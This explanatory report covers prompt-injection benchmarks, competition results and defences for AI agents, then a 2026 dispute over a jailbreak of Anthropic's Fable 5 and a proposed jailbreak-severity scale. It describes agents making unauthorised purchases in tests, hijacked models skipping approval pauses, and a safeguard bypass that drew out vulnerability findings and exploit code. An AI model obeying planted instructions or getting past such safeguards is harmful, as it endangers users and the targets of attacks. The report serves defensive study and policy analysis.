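The agent can also ask the user to confirm consequential actions. OpenAI tested a policy that tells its models when to pause for approval, for example before some purchases. GPT-5.6 Sol made unauthorised transactions in 38.0% of the relevant tests without the policy and 7.4% with it. For GPT-6 Astra, the rate fell from 6.8% to 4.3%. These tests used ambiguous instructions and confusing permissions rather than planted attacks, so they show that confirmation reduces mistakes but not how well it stops prompt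 injection. Because the policy is a set of instructions to the model, a hijacked model might skip the pause. Ordinary software that held every payment until the user approved it would avoid that weakness.

Confirmation takes up the user's time, and people who see many requests may start approving them without reading. Attacks are also hard for users to catch afterwards. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues point out in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) that users mostly look at an agent's final answer, and that the full record of its actions is usually too long to check.

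### From fixed benchmarks to adaptive attackers

AgentDojo, published in 2024, became one of the standard benchmarks for comparing these defences. It gives an agent everyday tasks, plants injections in the data its tools return, and measures how often the attacks work and how often the agent still finishes the user's task. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) reports that CaMeL stopped nearly all AgentDojo attacks while performing tasks about as well.

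Tests that use fixed attacks become less informative as developers prepare for them. Off-the-shelf attacks on the AgentDojo benchmark succeeded less than 0.5% of the time against PIPETTE-trained agents, but attackers who could revise their attempts about 250 times succeeded on up to 10% of the 40 hardest tasks. Anthropic has stopped reporting an older benchmark because several releases of its models had scored at or near the maximum, and OpenAI has retired two tests for the same reason.

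Human attackers provide a more demanding test. Dziemian and colleagues ran a public competition through the security company Gray Swan, in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models. In most scenarios, an attack counted only if the agent took the harmful action and its final answer gave the user no sign of it. Attackers succeeded 8,648 times, with success rates ranging from 0.5% of attempts against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. They still beat Opus 4.5 in 13 of the 37 scenarios that counted towards the results.

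Unlike most real attackers, the contestants could see the conversation up to the point of attack and knew exactly which action to aim for. The paper therefore treats the rates as an upper bound for attacks that get a single turn with the agent. Gray Swan, which sells security testing, and several model developers took part in the research, but the competition let outsiders attack rival models under the same rules.

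Gray Swan has repeated the competition through 2026, most recently in August, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). Developers now test their new models against collections of the competition's successful attacks. Anthropic tested 1,130 attacks and estimated that an attacker with 15 attempts would succeed 2.0% of the time against Claude Opus 5 and 20.0% against GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI used 1,810 attacks and reported success rates, also with 15 attempts, of 8.5% against GPT-6 Astra and 27.0% against GPT-5.6 Sol.

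These collections differ, so Opus 5's 2.0% and Astra's 8.5% are not directly comparable. GPT-5.6 Sol appears in both, which allows a rough comparison. Attackers succeeded against Opus 5 about a tenth as often as against Sol, and against Astra about a third as often. This suggests that Opus 5 resists attacks better, but each company ran the comparison with its own model, and one shared reference point is not enough to settle the ranking.

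Changing the test can reverse the ranking of models from the same company. In OpenAI's August 2026 tests, Luna was the most robust of three GPT-5.6 models. Indirect attacks succeeded against it 2.94% of the time, compared with 3.32% for Terra and 3.77% for Sol, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*. On the Gray Swan attacks that Anthropic ran, Luna was the least robust. The attack success rate after 15 attempts was 43.9% for Luna, 30.4% for Terra and 20.0% for Sol.

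Newer models are not always safer. *INFUSE* (2026), a benchmark, found that attackers compromised GPT-5 in 26.3% of runs, GPT-5.4 in 12.6% and the small GPT-5-Nano in 8.4%. The average across all models tested was 19.6% when a language model judged the results and 15.4% when fixed checks did. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 3.2%, but only because a spending limit cut its runs short.

### Why the number of attempts matters

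Suppose a single attack works 1% of the time and each attempt is independent of the others. The chance that one attempt fails is 0.99, and the chance that 100 attempts all fail is 0.99^100, or about 37%. So the chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − 0.99^100 ≈ 0.63, or about 63%.

If each attempt at prompt injection had an independent 1% chance of success, an attacker would have just under a 10% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts, and about a 95% chance in 300. A success rate therefore means little unless the developer also says how many attempts the attacker had.

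Real prompt injection attempts are not independent. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that very strong attacks against Opus 4.5 succeeded 4.7% of the time on one attempt, 33.6% within ten and 63% within 100. Assuming independence would have given about 38% within ten, which is fairly close, and 99% within 100, which is far too high.

One likely reason is that an average combines easy and hard targets. In a hypothetical case where half the scenarios resist every attack and attacks on the other half succeed 2% of the time, the average success rate is 1%. After 100 attempts on each scenario, the attacker would have succeeded in about 87% of the weak scenarios and none of the strong ones, or about 43% overall. Further attempts would bring the total closer to 50% but never above it.

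A model that blocks almost every prompt injection attempt can still be vulnerable to an attacker who keeps trying. In Anthropic's coding tests, an automated attacker from Gray Swan had 200 attempts at each of 40 scenarios. Only 0.56% of its attempts against Opus 5 worked, but it succeeded at least once in 13 of the scenarios.

A model's resistance to prompt injection also depends on the setting. Claude Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment, VentureBeat reported. When the same model operated a computer through its graphical interface, attackers succeeded 17.8% of the time on the first attempt and 78.6% by the 200th. With added safeguards, the rate by the 200th attempt was 57.1%.

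Outside a laboratory, an attacker who tries 200 times against one company risks detection. But an instruction planted on a public web page can reach every agent that visits the page, so the attacker can make many attempts without choosing a victim. Those attempts are not fully independent, since many of the agents may use the same model, which may respond to the instruction in much the same way on most visits.

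### Better models or safer systems?

Anthropic's tests of Opus 5 allow a partial comparison because the company tested its models both with and without added safeguards. The table shows the number of scenarios in which at least one attack succeeded when the models used extended thinking.

| Setting | Attempts per scenario | Model | Model alone | With added safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 200 | Opus 4.8 | 23 of 40 | 15 of 40 |
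| | | Mythos 5 | 8 of 40 | 11 of 40 |
| | | Opus 5 | 13 of 40 | 4 of 40 |
| Computer use | 200 | Opus 4.8 | 7 of 14 | 8 of 14 |
| | | Mythos 5 | 4 of 14 | 3 of 14 |
| | | Opus 5 | 1 of 14 | 1 of 14 |
| Browser use | 10 | Opus 4.8 | 81 of 129 | 1 of 129 |
| | | Mythos 5 | 71 of 129 | 0 of 129 |
| | | Opus 5 | 11 of 129 | 0 of 129 |

The safeguards for coding and computer use were the probes that screen incoming material. They helped protect Opus 5 in coding but made little difference in computer use, and for two models the number of broken scenarios rose slightly, probably by chance. In computer use, replacing Opus 4.8 with Opus 5 improved security far more than adding probes to Opus 4.8.

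For browser use, Anthropic tested the full auto mode, which also blocks dangerous actions, and it protected even the weaker models almost completely. Without safeguards, even the very capable Mythos 5 failed in more than half the browser scenarios. The test didn't separate the effect of the probes from that of the action classifier, but the probes' weak results elsewhere suggest that the classifier accounted for much of the improvement.

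The zero for Opus 5 is good evidence, but it doesn't show that attacks are impossible. Even if the 129 scenarios were a random sample of real ones, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 2.3%, at 95% confidence. Anthropic chose the scenarios and allowed only ten attempts at each, and the result applies to Opus 5 with auto mode on.

The competition results also support putting limits around the model. Dziemian and colleagues tried the 44 attacks that had beaten Opus 4.5 on other models, where they succeeded between 44% and 81% of the time. They think this points to a weakness that many models share, and they recommend designs that keep untrusted text from controlling an agent's actions. Better training reduces how often attacks succeed, as the fall from 81 broken browser scenarios to 11 shows, but an attacker who finds a new method may be able to use it against several companies'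 models.

CaMeL has the strongest case for tasks that a planner can specify in advance, because its protection does not depend on a model recognising the attack. Its reported results come from AgentDojo, an older and less demanding test than those now in use, and there is less evidence about how much useful work CaMeL blocks in a real company. For payments, deletions and messages containing private data, I would trust fixed limits more than a low attack success rate. Such limits help less when an agent has to decide what to do from what it reads, since the harmful action may be one it needs permission to take. For example, a coding agent must be able to change code, so these limits may not stop it from following a planted instruction to weaken a login check.

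## Why did the US government suspend Claude Fable 5?

The US government suspended Claude Fable 5 three days after its release because officials believed a bypass found by Amazon gave the public access to the hacking abilities of Mythos 5. Anthropic said the bypass was minor. The Commerce Department used export controls, the rules on what US companies may send abroad, and kept them on both models for 18 days. It had never before used them to restrict access to an AI model.

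### From the launch to the shutdown

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on June 9, 2026. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* cites a source close to the company who says Anthropic had told the government the date several times and heard no objection. The think tank CEPA notes that both the US and the UK reviewed Fable 5 before its release. But Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* cites several sources who say the government had warned Anthropic that this release would be the first test of the June 2 executive order, which set up voluntary vetting of advanced models.

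Amazon has invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power. Within two days of the launch, Amazon researchers found a way past some of Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic later said the model had identified software vulnerabilities for them and, in one case, written code showing how to exploit a flaw. Amazon told Anthropic about the finding, and on June 11 Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, also told Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent.

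Accounts differ on whether Amazon set out to alert the government. Herrera and Nolan (2026), in *The week that changed AI*, cite two sources who say that Jassy mentioned the bypass on a scheduled White House call about something else, then followed officials' advice to raise it with Bessent. Jassy also told Bessent that he was worried about the hacking abilities of every company's most advanced models. Cai and Haslett (2026), in Politico's *Inside the whirlwind 24 hours*, cite a person who says the administration had asked Amazon for feedback. Axios reported that at least five other companies also called senior officials between Thursday evening and Friday morning.

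The White House asked the National Security Agency (NSA), which gathers electronic intelligence, to help review the finding. The agency said Fable 5's safeguards could be removed, according to *Anthropic Is Still at Odds With the White House* (2026). On Friday morning, Bessent, White House chief of staff Susie Wiles, National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross and other officials met to decide what to do.

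An Anthropic source told Axios that the government called at about 1 p.m. and gave the company 90 minutes to take down both models because of a "national security threat", without explaining the threat. Administration officials told Cai and Haslett that they could not at first reach Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, because he was at a wellness retreat. Anthropic's spokesperson called this "absolutely false".

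Amodei then joined three calls with senior officials. He argued that the bypass was specific and much less dangerous than one that removed all of the model's safeguards. Bessent and Cairncross did not accept this, and Anthropic kept the models online.

In a letter that reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m., Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick warned of civil and criminal penalties. By about 10 p.m., the company had taken both models offline for everyone. Quartz (2026) reported that President Trump had personally authorised the restriction.

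### How export controls reach people inside the United States

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers the Export Administration Regulations. They cover goods, software and "technology", which roughly means the information needed to develop, produce or use a controlled item.

These rules can apply even when nothing crosses a border. Suppose a company in Texas gives controlled chip designs to a Canadian engineer in its office. The law treats this as an export to Canada, the engineer's country of citizenship, and lawyers call it a deemed export. US citizens and lawful permanent residents do not count as foreign persons, so the company could give them the same designs without a licence.

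BIS can impose a licence requirement on a single company by sending it an "is informed" letter, which takes effect at once and without public consultation. It had previously used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China. Lutnick's letter required Anthropic to get a licence before any export, reexport or transfer of Mythos 5 or Fable 5 to a foreign person anywhere, including its own foreign employees. He cited two legal grounds, which the law firm Mayer Brown sets out in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026):

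- A section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the department place interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security.
- A section of the regulations lets BIS require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will end up with military-intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia.

Anthropic said it could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it could comply only by shutting out everyone.

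The order technically allowed Americans to keep using Fable 5, but in practice it produced the complete shutdown that officials had demanded earlier that day. An American criminal could exploit a bypass as easily as a foreign one, so the order fit concerns about foreign intelligence services better than concerns about the bypass itself.

### Is using a model an export?

The licence requirement for ordinary users depends on whether Anthropic exports something when a foreigner asks Fable 5 a question and gets an answer. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* calls it a considerable stretch to treat this as an export. A deemed export requires a "release" of technology or source code, and a Fable 5 user never sees the model's weights, design or code. In a 2016 rule, BIS explained that potential access to a technology is not a release if it does not reveal the technology.

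BIS had also told companies in advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software over the internet was not an export. The opinions were still on its website when Mayer Brown wrote at the end of June. In January the House of Representatives had passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export law to this kind of use. Mayer Brown takes the bill as a sign that lawmakers thought BIS lacked the power to regulate it.

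Commerce could argue, for example, that access lets a rival extract the technology through distillation, in which someone sends a model huge numbers of questions and trains another model on the replies. Anthropic itself has accused Chinese companies of doing this. Harvard Law Review replies that skilled people can sometimes reconstruct an ordinary program's source code from the version that a computer runs, but the rules do not treat sharing that version as a deemed export.

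Rozenshtein (2026, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*) suggests that the model's answers could themselves be controlled technology. If Fable 5 told a foreign user how to develop or operate a controlled hacking tool, Anthropic would have released that information, even if the user learned nothing about the model itself. This is probably the government's better argument, but it covers only dangerous answers, not harmless ones such as help with a cover letter. To justify blocking every foreign user, Commerce would have to show that Anthropic's safeguards could not prevent the dangerous answers. The legal case would then depend on how serious the bypass was, which the two sides dispute. Lutnick's letter also restricted the models as a whole and did not mention particular answers.

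Rozenshtein called the legal authority plausible, but he wrote the day before Bloomberg published the letter and had to infer its legal basis. Lawyers who saw the stated grounds were more doubtful. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities give some factual support to the fear about foreign military intelligence, but says it is unprecedented to use a provision about particular countries to restrict every foreign person. Charlie Bullock, a researcher at the legal institute LawAI, told Herrera and Nolan that the letter was "on very shaky legal ground".

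On June 23, Legion LegalTech, a Fable 5 customer with employees in Canada, sued to overturn the order. Commerce withdrew the licence requirement a week later, so the court may never need to decide whether access to the model counts as an export. In July, BIS head Jeffrey Kessler told a House committee that the order had not gone through an interagency review and did not need to, according to S&P Global (2026). Officials from several agencies had discussed the order before Lutnick signed it, but a formal review might have examined the legal theory as well as the security concern.

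William Reinsch, who once ran export controls at the Commerce Department, sees the case as an example of a policy problem that also arose with night-vision equipment, communications satellites and encryption. In *Anthropic and the Export Control Dilemma*, a column for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, he argues that controls that are too loose let adversaries acquire useful military technology, while controls that are too strict cut the revenue US companies need for their next products and push foreign buyers towards other suppliers. Reinsch thinks unregulated access to advanced AI is dangerous but doubts that any technical fix to a model will be permanent. He offers no better form of control and concludes that the US should concentrate on innovating faster than its rivals.

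### The government's reasons

Lutnick's stated reason in his letter was the risk of misuse by military intelligence in countries such as China and Russia, according to a Reuters report relayed by Kim (2026) in *U.S. Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's 'Mythos' Over Concerns of Misuse*. Anthropic complained that the letter gave no specific details of the concern. Accounts of what Wiles and Cairncross thought come mainly from officials who spoke anonymously.

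David Sacks, an adviser to Trump and formerly his AI czar, gave a fuller account on X, as described in Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026). He wrote that a trusted partner had found a way to bypass the safeguards that separate Fable 5 from the unrestricted hacking abilities of Mythos. According to Sacks, the administration asked Amodei to fix the bypass or withdraw the model, and it imposed the controls "reluctantly" after Amodei refused. Sacks argued that a bypass that lets someone operate a cyberweapon must be serious.

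If the bypass did that, the government had a strong case for the suspension. Anthropic itself had held back a model of this class in April, and it had relied on safeguards when it released Fable 5. Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook* reports that the AI researcher Yann LeCun blamed the episode on Amodei's "fear mongering".

But there is little public evidence that the bypass went that far. Anthropic gave Amazon's report to Katie Moussouris, the chief executive of Luta Security, who told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with it. She thought the model had given the researchers the kind of help it should give defenders. The NSA's reported conclusion is hard to weigh without knowing what the agency tested. Anthropic expects someone to find a universal jailbreak eventually, so the dispute is over whether Amazon had already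 stripped away the safeguards.

Officials also objected to how Anthropic responded. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that the company showed a "lack of seriousness" and could have avoided the controls by fixing the bypass or pausing access. A source close to Anthropic told Fox Business that it never refused to fix anything. Both accounts could be true. Anthropic did not withdraw the model when officials asked, but it could hardly have fixed the bypass in 90 minutes, since by its own estimate adjusting a classifier often takes days.

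Some officials were already worried about who had access to Mythos. Herrera and Nolan relay a Washington Post report that the administration had approved a list of 111 trusted organisations, many of them overseas, and that Anthropic later told officials it had added about 50 more. The additions included a South Korean telecommunications company that the administration suspected of ties to China. The Post reported that the NSA was pushing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out. A source close to Anthropic said Anthropic quickly cut off a telecommunications company's access when the government asked.

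*White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (Albergotti, 2026) also cites a person who says the White House acted partly because it suspected that a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. Anthropic says that officials never raised this in the talks about the bypass. Still, a concern about access would explain why the order covered Mythos 5, which only approved partners could use and which already lacked the cyber safeguards that Amazon had bypassed in Fable 5. The Amazon report may therefore have prompted an action that part of the government already wanted.

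On the day of Jassy's call, Senator Mark Warner, the vice-chair of the Senate Intelligence Committee, told a hearing that Mythos "broke into almost all of our classified systems" within hours. He named General Joshua Rudd, who heads the NSA, as his source.

An unnamed official gave a more limited account in the Associated Press' *Anthropic’s Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says* (2026). The official said Mythos had identified vulnerabilities within hours during a test with intelligence agencies, but that this did not mean it could exploit them in that time. The Next Web's *Anthropic’s Mythos found flaws in classified US systems during a government test* (2026) stresses that the agencies were testing their own defences and that no outsider had broken in. According to IBTimes UK's *Reporters Debunk Anthropic Mythos NSA Breach Claims*, Shashank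 Joshi, the defence editor of The Economist, had quoted Warner and later said the quote had lost crucial context as it spread online.

The test is still some evidence that Mythos can quickly find flaws in well-protected systems, but it is not evidence about Fable 5's safeguards, and no report connects it to Lutnick's order. Warner mentioned it to argue for mandatory testing before release. The NSA may also have lost access to Mythos because of the dispute. Reuters' *Anthropic's Mythos finds vulnerabilities in classified US govt systems* (2026) relays a New York Times report that it did, although The Next Web wrote that the agency could keep using the model on classified networks.

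### Anthropic's reply

Anthropic responded the same evening in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). It said the government had given it only verbal evidence of the bypass. After reviewing a report that it believed was the basis for the order, it called the technique narrow. It said the flaws the model found were minor and already known, and that other public models could find them too. It also said that it had spent thousands of hours testing Fable 5's safeguards with outside groups, including the US government and the UK's AI Security Institute, and that no one had found a universal jailbreak.

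The company also argued that nobody could meet the government's demand. It suspects that no developer can currently make a model that resists every jailbreak, so it aims to make bypasses either narrow or very expensive and to detect attacks quickly. It said that companies would essentially have to stop releasing new models if one narrow bypass were enough reason to recall one.

This argument is strong if the government wanted perfect safeguards. Herrera and Nolan write that, according to press accounts, officials insisted on safeguards that no one could bypass, and many security experts say no known technique achieves this. An administration official took a narrower position, telling Axios that other models did not reach the level of Mythos and so did not pose the same threat. A rule based on that position would leave most releases alone for now but affect more companies as their models caught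 up.

When Anthropic first described the bypass on June 12, it mentioned only the discovery of a few minor vulnerabilities. On June 30, it described Amazon's report again and added that the model had also produced code demonstrating an exploit. Anthropic maintained that this gave attackers nothing new, but the finding was somewhat more serious than its first statement had implied.

More than 100 cybersecurity experts and executives asked the administration in a letter to lift the order. They said Mythos models were "quite good" but "not uniquely good" at finding and exploiting flaws, and that taking them away would hurt defenders more than adversaries. Their assessment supports Anthropic's view of the bypass, but it fits less well with the company's reason for withholding Mythos in April, which was that its skills were exceptional.

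Two days before the order, Amodei had published an essay calling for mandatory outside testing and a government power to block models with unacceptable risks. Anthropic wanted any such power to come from a law with a process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". The confidential letter, sent a little over four hours after the government first demanded a withdrawal, fell far short of that standard. Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, called the order "baffling" because the administration had been willing to loosen controls on chip sales to China while it cut allied governments off from the models.

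### The Pentagon dispute

Anthropic was already fighting the Defense Department in court. The Pentagon wanted a contract allowing it to use Anthropic's models for "any lawful purpose", and Anthropic wanted to rule out autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. When the talks failed, the administration ordered federal agencies to stop using the models and labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk", a label it had never given a US company. The evidence that this dispute led to the June order is circumstantial. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the export controls and wrote of throwing the company out of the Pentagon that "every passing day proves why that was the right move". The letter also named only Anthropic. However, Sacks denied any connection, and the officials most involved in June had recently tried to improve relations. Bessent and Wiles met Amodei in April while the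 lawsuit was under way, according to Axios' *Bessent and Wiles met Anthropic's Amodei in sign of thaw* (2026). The government also reviewed an OpenAI model in June, which suggests that its concern was not limited to Anthropic. The earlier fight probably reduced trust between the two sides and made a quick settlement harder, but no public document shows that it caused the order.

### How the suspension ended

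Talks began the next day. Lutnick and Cairncross represented the government, and co-founder Tom Brown and policy chief Sarah Heck represented Anthropic, which also sent senior security researchers to Washington. By June 16 the talks had deadlocked, but two days later Politico reported that the sides were working on a deal that included a shared way to judge future bypasses.

The government eased its restrictions on Mythos 5 first. In a June 26 letter, Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had made "significant progress" and that appropriate safeguards were in place, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). He dropped the licence requirement for a list of approved organisations and reserved the right to change the list at any time. Axios noted that it was unclear how Anthropic had addressed the government's concerns.

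| Date | Mythos 5 | Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| June 12 | Licence required for every foreign person | Licence required for every foreign person |
| June 26 | No licence required for approved organisations, their foreign employees or Anthropic's foreign employees | No change |
| June 30 | No licence required | No licence required |

The version with fewer safeguards came back first. That makes sense if the government cared most about who used the models, since it could vet a list of organisations but not the whole public.

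Anthropic worked with the government to train a new classifier for Fable 5 that targets the behaviour in Amazon's report. Anthropic says the classifier blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, and that in the rest the model may give information too vague to help an attacker. Anthropic's figure covers only that technique, so it is weak evidence of how Fable 5 would handle a different one.

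Anthropic said the technique had reached only into the safety margin. The fix therefore blocked work that the company considered routine defence. It also caused more mistaken blocks on ordinary coding and debugging.

Anthropic reports that researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests models for the Commerce Department, examined both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. If that account is accurate, the department's own testers thought well of the safeguards in place when Lutnick ordered the suspension, though they might still have thought the reported bypass should be fixed.

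Lutnick withdrew the remaining controls on June 30 in a letter to Brown. In exchange, Anthropic agreed to watch for security risks and deal with them, to help write standards for later models, and to tell the government about malicious activity, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*. Anthropic described its side of the arrangement as four commitments:

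- It will give government testers expanded early access to models that advance national-security capabilities, and to their safeguards, before a broad release.
- It will quickly investigate significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse, tell the relevant agencies, and share its new safeguards for independent testing.
- It will set up teams and provide computing power for joint security research.
- It will work with the government and other developers on a voluntary standard for testing and security.

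Anthropic says the commitments combine existing work with new proposals. It had worked with US agencies on pre-release testing for nearly two years, and the government had helped test Fable 5's safeguards before the launch, so the first commitment mostly expands an existing arrangement.

Anthropic restored public access to Fable 5 on July 1. Mythos 5 at first returned only for a set of US organisations. Although Commerce no longer required a licence, Anthropic said it was still coordinating with the government on when its other Glasswing partners, including those abroad, would get the model back.

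## How is the seriousness of a bypass judged?

Anthropic and the government agreed that Amazon's researchers had bypassed some of Fable 5's safeguards. They disagreed about how much this would help an attacker and had no common way to measure it. Anthropic responded by running its own test, then proposed a scale for rating any jailbreak that helps with hacking.

### The comparison with weaker models

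During the suspension, Anthropic checked whether other models could do what Fable 5 had done for Amazon. It reports that Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, could find the same flaws. It also reports that every model it tried could write the exploit demonstration from Amazon's report, and names eight of them, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its smaller models.

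If these results are right, Fable 5's answers gave attackers only what they could already get. Kimi K2.7 matters most here because no company can block an attacker who runs a downloaded copy.

However, the test covers only the flaws in Amazon's report. Techzine's *As Fable 5 returns, Anthropic wants to write the frontier AI rulebook* calls the jailbreak minor at most, though it admits to very limited knowledge of the specifics. An earlier Techzine article reported that the researchers had used code with publicly known flaws. Finding those is fairly easy, and a test on which Haiku 4.5 does as well as Fable 5 can't measure how much more Fable 5 can do.

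The models differ widely on harder tasks. When Anthropic introduced Mythos Preview, it reported that Opus 4.6 had turned flaws in Firefox's JavaScript engine into working exploits twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview had done so 181 times. The security vendor FireCompass quotes an Anthropic table in which Mythos 5 scores 78% on ExploitBench, the exploit-building test, compared with 40% for Opus 4.8 and 34% for GPT-5.5.

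A more informative test would use Amazon's technique to ask Fable 5 for one of these harder tasks. If the classifiers still blocked the work, the technique would be as limited as Anthropic says. Anthropic states that the technique exposed no hacking ability unique to Mythos, but its announcement includes no result from such a test and no count of the attempts each model needed. Anthropic also ran the comparison on its own product while trying to get it back on sale. Most of the models are public, but outsiders would need Amazon's report to repeat the comparison.

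### Narrow and universal jailbreaks

Anthropic also judges a jailbreak by how much it unblocks. A minor jailbreak reaches only the safety margin. A narrow harmful jailbreak produces one specific kind of dangerous output, and Anthropic usually rates it low to moderate in severity. Universal jailbreaks concern the company most. On June 30, Anthropic classified every reported jailbreak of Fable 5 as minor.

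Breadth matters because someone whose jailbreak works only for scanning a network needs another to build an exploit. But breadth alone is a poor measure of risk. A narrow jailbreak that reveals one unknown flaw in software used by thousands of hospitals could do more damage than a universal jailbreak of a weak model.

Definitions of a "universal" jailbreak also differ. CNAS's *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from a Washington think tank, uses the term for one piece of added text that works on many requests, possibly in unrelated subjects. In Anthropic's 2025 trials, a jailbreak could qualify by getting detailed answers to most of a short list of questions about chemical weapons. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* reported that Anthropic and its partners planned to agree on a standard definition. Until they do, claims that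 no universal jailbreak was found are hard to compare between companies.

### The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale

In July, Anthropic published an early draft of the Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale, which it was developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Project Glasswing partners. It wanted developers and governments to be able to describe the risk of a jailbreak in the same terms. The scale rates what a jailbreak gives attackers that they would not otherwise have had, and how soon they could use it. An assessor scores four axes:

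| Axis | Question | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far does the jailbreak take an attacker beyond existing tools? | Public tools or other available models can already do the same | Output at the level of a human expert, or a large saving of time for experts, with severe consequences if misused |
| Breadth | How many targets, tasks or types of attack does it work on? | A single vulnerability | Many different targets and types of attack |
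| Ease of weaponization | How much work does it take to turn the technique into an attack? | Skilled prompting and many retries | One prompt, or success on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | How easily can an attacker obtain the technique? | It takes months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter keeps it secret | It is already public, or very easy to find |

Capability gain and ease of weaponization measure different kinds of skill. If a jailbreak takes weeks of clever prompting but then produces an exploit that would impress a professional hacker, it scores high on capability gain and low on ease of weaponization. If it instead produced twenty exploits and only an expert could tell which one worked, its capability gain would be lower, because the attacker would still need that expertise.

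The assessor adds the four scores, and the total gives one of five levels:

- CJS-0: none, or informational
- CJS-1: low
- CJS-2: medium
- CJS-3: high
- CJS-4: critical

Anthropic intends each level to be several times more serious than the one below it. A jailbreak with zero capability gain gets CJS-0, however broad, easy or well known it is. Otherwise the total score determines the level, which the assessor can raise but not lower.

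Anthropic gives several reasons for raising a jailbreak's severity level. The jailbreak may have produced something dangerous enough to need its own response, such as a new critical flaw in widely used software. The developer may be unable to fix the problem soon. The jailbreak may also become much worse when combined with other jailbreaks that remain unfixed.

This discretion makes up for a weakness in adding up the scores. A technique with the highest capability gain might work on only one vulnerability, need great skill and be known to one team. It would earn points on only one axis, so its total could be lower than that of a technique that offers a slight gain but is broad, easy and public. The ratings of some of the most dangerous techniques would then depend on an assessor's judgement.

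Anthropic, for example, rates a publicly shared prompt that disables a model's safety behaviour across many offensive tasks as CJS-4 (Mitchell, 2026, *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks*). It rates a harmless SQL injection example of the kind found in common tutorials as CJS-0.

Anthropic plans to use the scale to decide how quickly to respond. For the most severe jailbreaks, such as one that criminals are using to cause devastating damage to power grids or banks, it promises to start deploying preliminary fixes as soon as it confirms the severity. It is also creating a team to watch the main reporting channels at all hours. But its announcement gives no severity level at which it would take a model offline, the step officials demanded in June.

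### Why the same finding can lose its rating

Anthropic illustrates capability gain with Log4Shell, a flaw in the logging tool Log4j, which is built into many Java programs. The flaw became public in December 2021 and let attackers run their own code on other people's servers. Anthropic imagines three cases in which someone jailbreaks a model and gets it to find the flaw.

In two of the three cases where a jailbroken model finds the Log4Shell flaw, the date is December 2021 and no other tool or model can find it. The jailbreak gives an attacker something new and extremely useful, so it rates as severe. In the third case, the date is today and every scanner detects the flaw, so the capability gain is zero and the jailbreak is rated CJS-0. The model does essentially the same thing in all three cases, but the rating drops in the third because the tools available to everyone else have improved.

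A CJS rating therefore needs a date. The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) for software flaws is more stable, because its base score, from 0 to 10, describes features of a flaw that should not change over time. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* describes Anthropic's proposal as explicitly modelled on CVSS and welcomes it as a sign that AI companies have reached the same conclusion security teams did years ago. The resemblance is useful, but a company that rated a jailbreak CJS-0 last year can't assume that the rating still means the same thing.

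### Rating the Amazon bypass

The ratings below illustrate how the scale might apply to Amazon's report. They do not come from Anthropic, Amazon or the government.

According to Anthropic, the researchers obtained known flaws and one exploit demonstration that weaker models could reproduce. On that account, the capability gain is zero, so the rating is CJS-0 regardless of the other axes. The technique was reportedly simple and the press soon described it, but neither fact would change the rating.

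The government says the technique gave the public access to the hacking abilities of Mythos 5. If so, the bypass would get the highest score for capability gain and a high score for breadth, since those abilities cover many kinds of attack. It would also score high on ease of weaponization because the technique was simple. Its discoverability score might start low, while only a few companies knew the technique, and rise once it became public. The total would probably put the bypass at or near the top of the scale.

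A small change in the evidence could also change the rating a lot. If Fable 5 found the flaws somewhat more reliably than the weaker models, an assessor might give it one point for capability gain instead of zero. The scoring would then no longer stop at that step, and the technique could gain many points for ease and discoverability because it is simple and public.

The public evidence favours a low rating. Katie Moussouris, the only outside expert to have read the report according to Techzine, says no jailbreak took place. But the scale alone would not have settled the dispute in June, because the two sides disagreed about the capability gain, which is an input to the scale.

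### What outside testers found

An assessment of one bypass is little evidence of how easily someone could find a worse one. Outside tests of the safeguards help to estimate this, though their designs vary widely.

Anthropic relayed CAISI's praise for the old and new safeguards but did not say how many testers were involved, how long they worked or how many attempts failed. CyberScoop reported that the new classifier would block Amazon's technique 99.9% of the time, which means one failure in a thousand tries. The figure in Anthropic's post is "over 99%", which could mean nearly ten.

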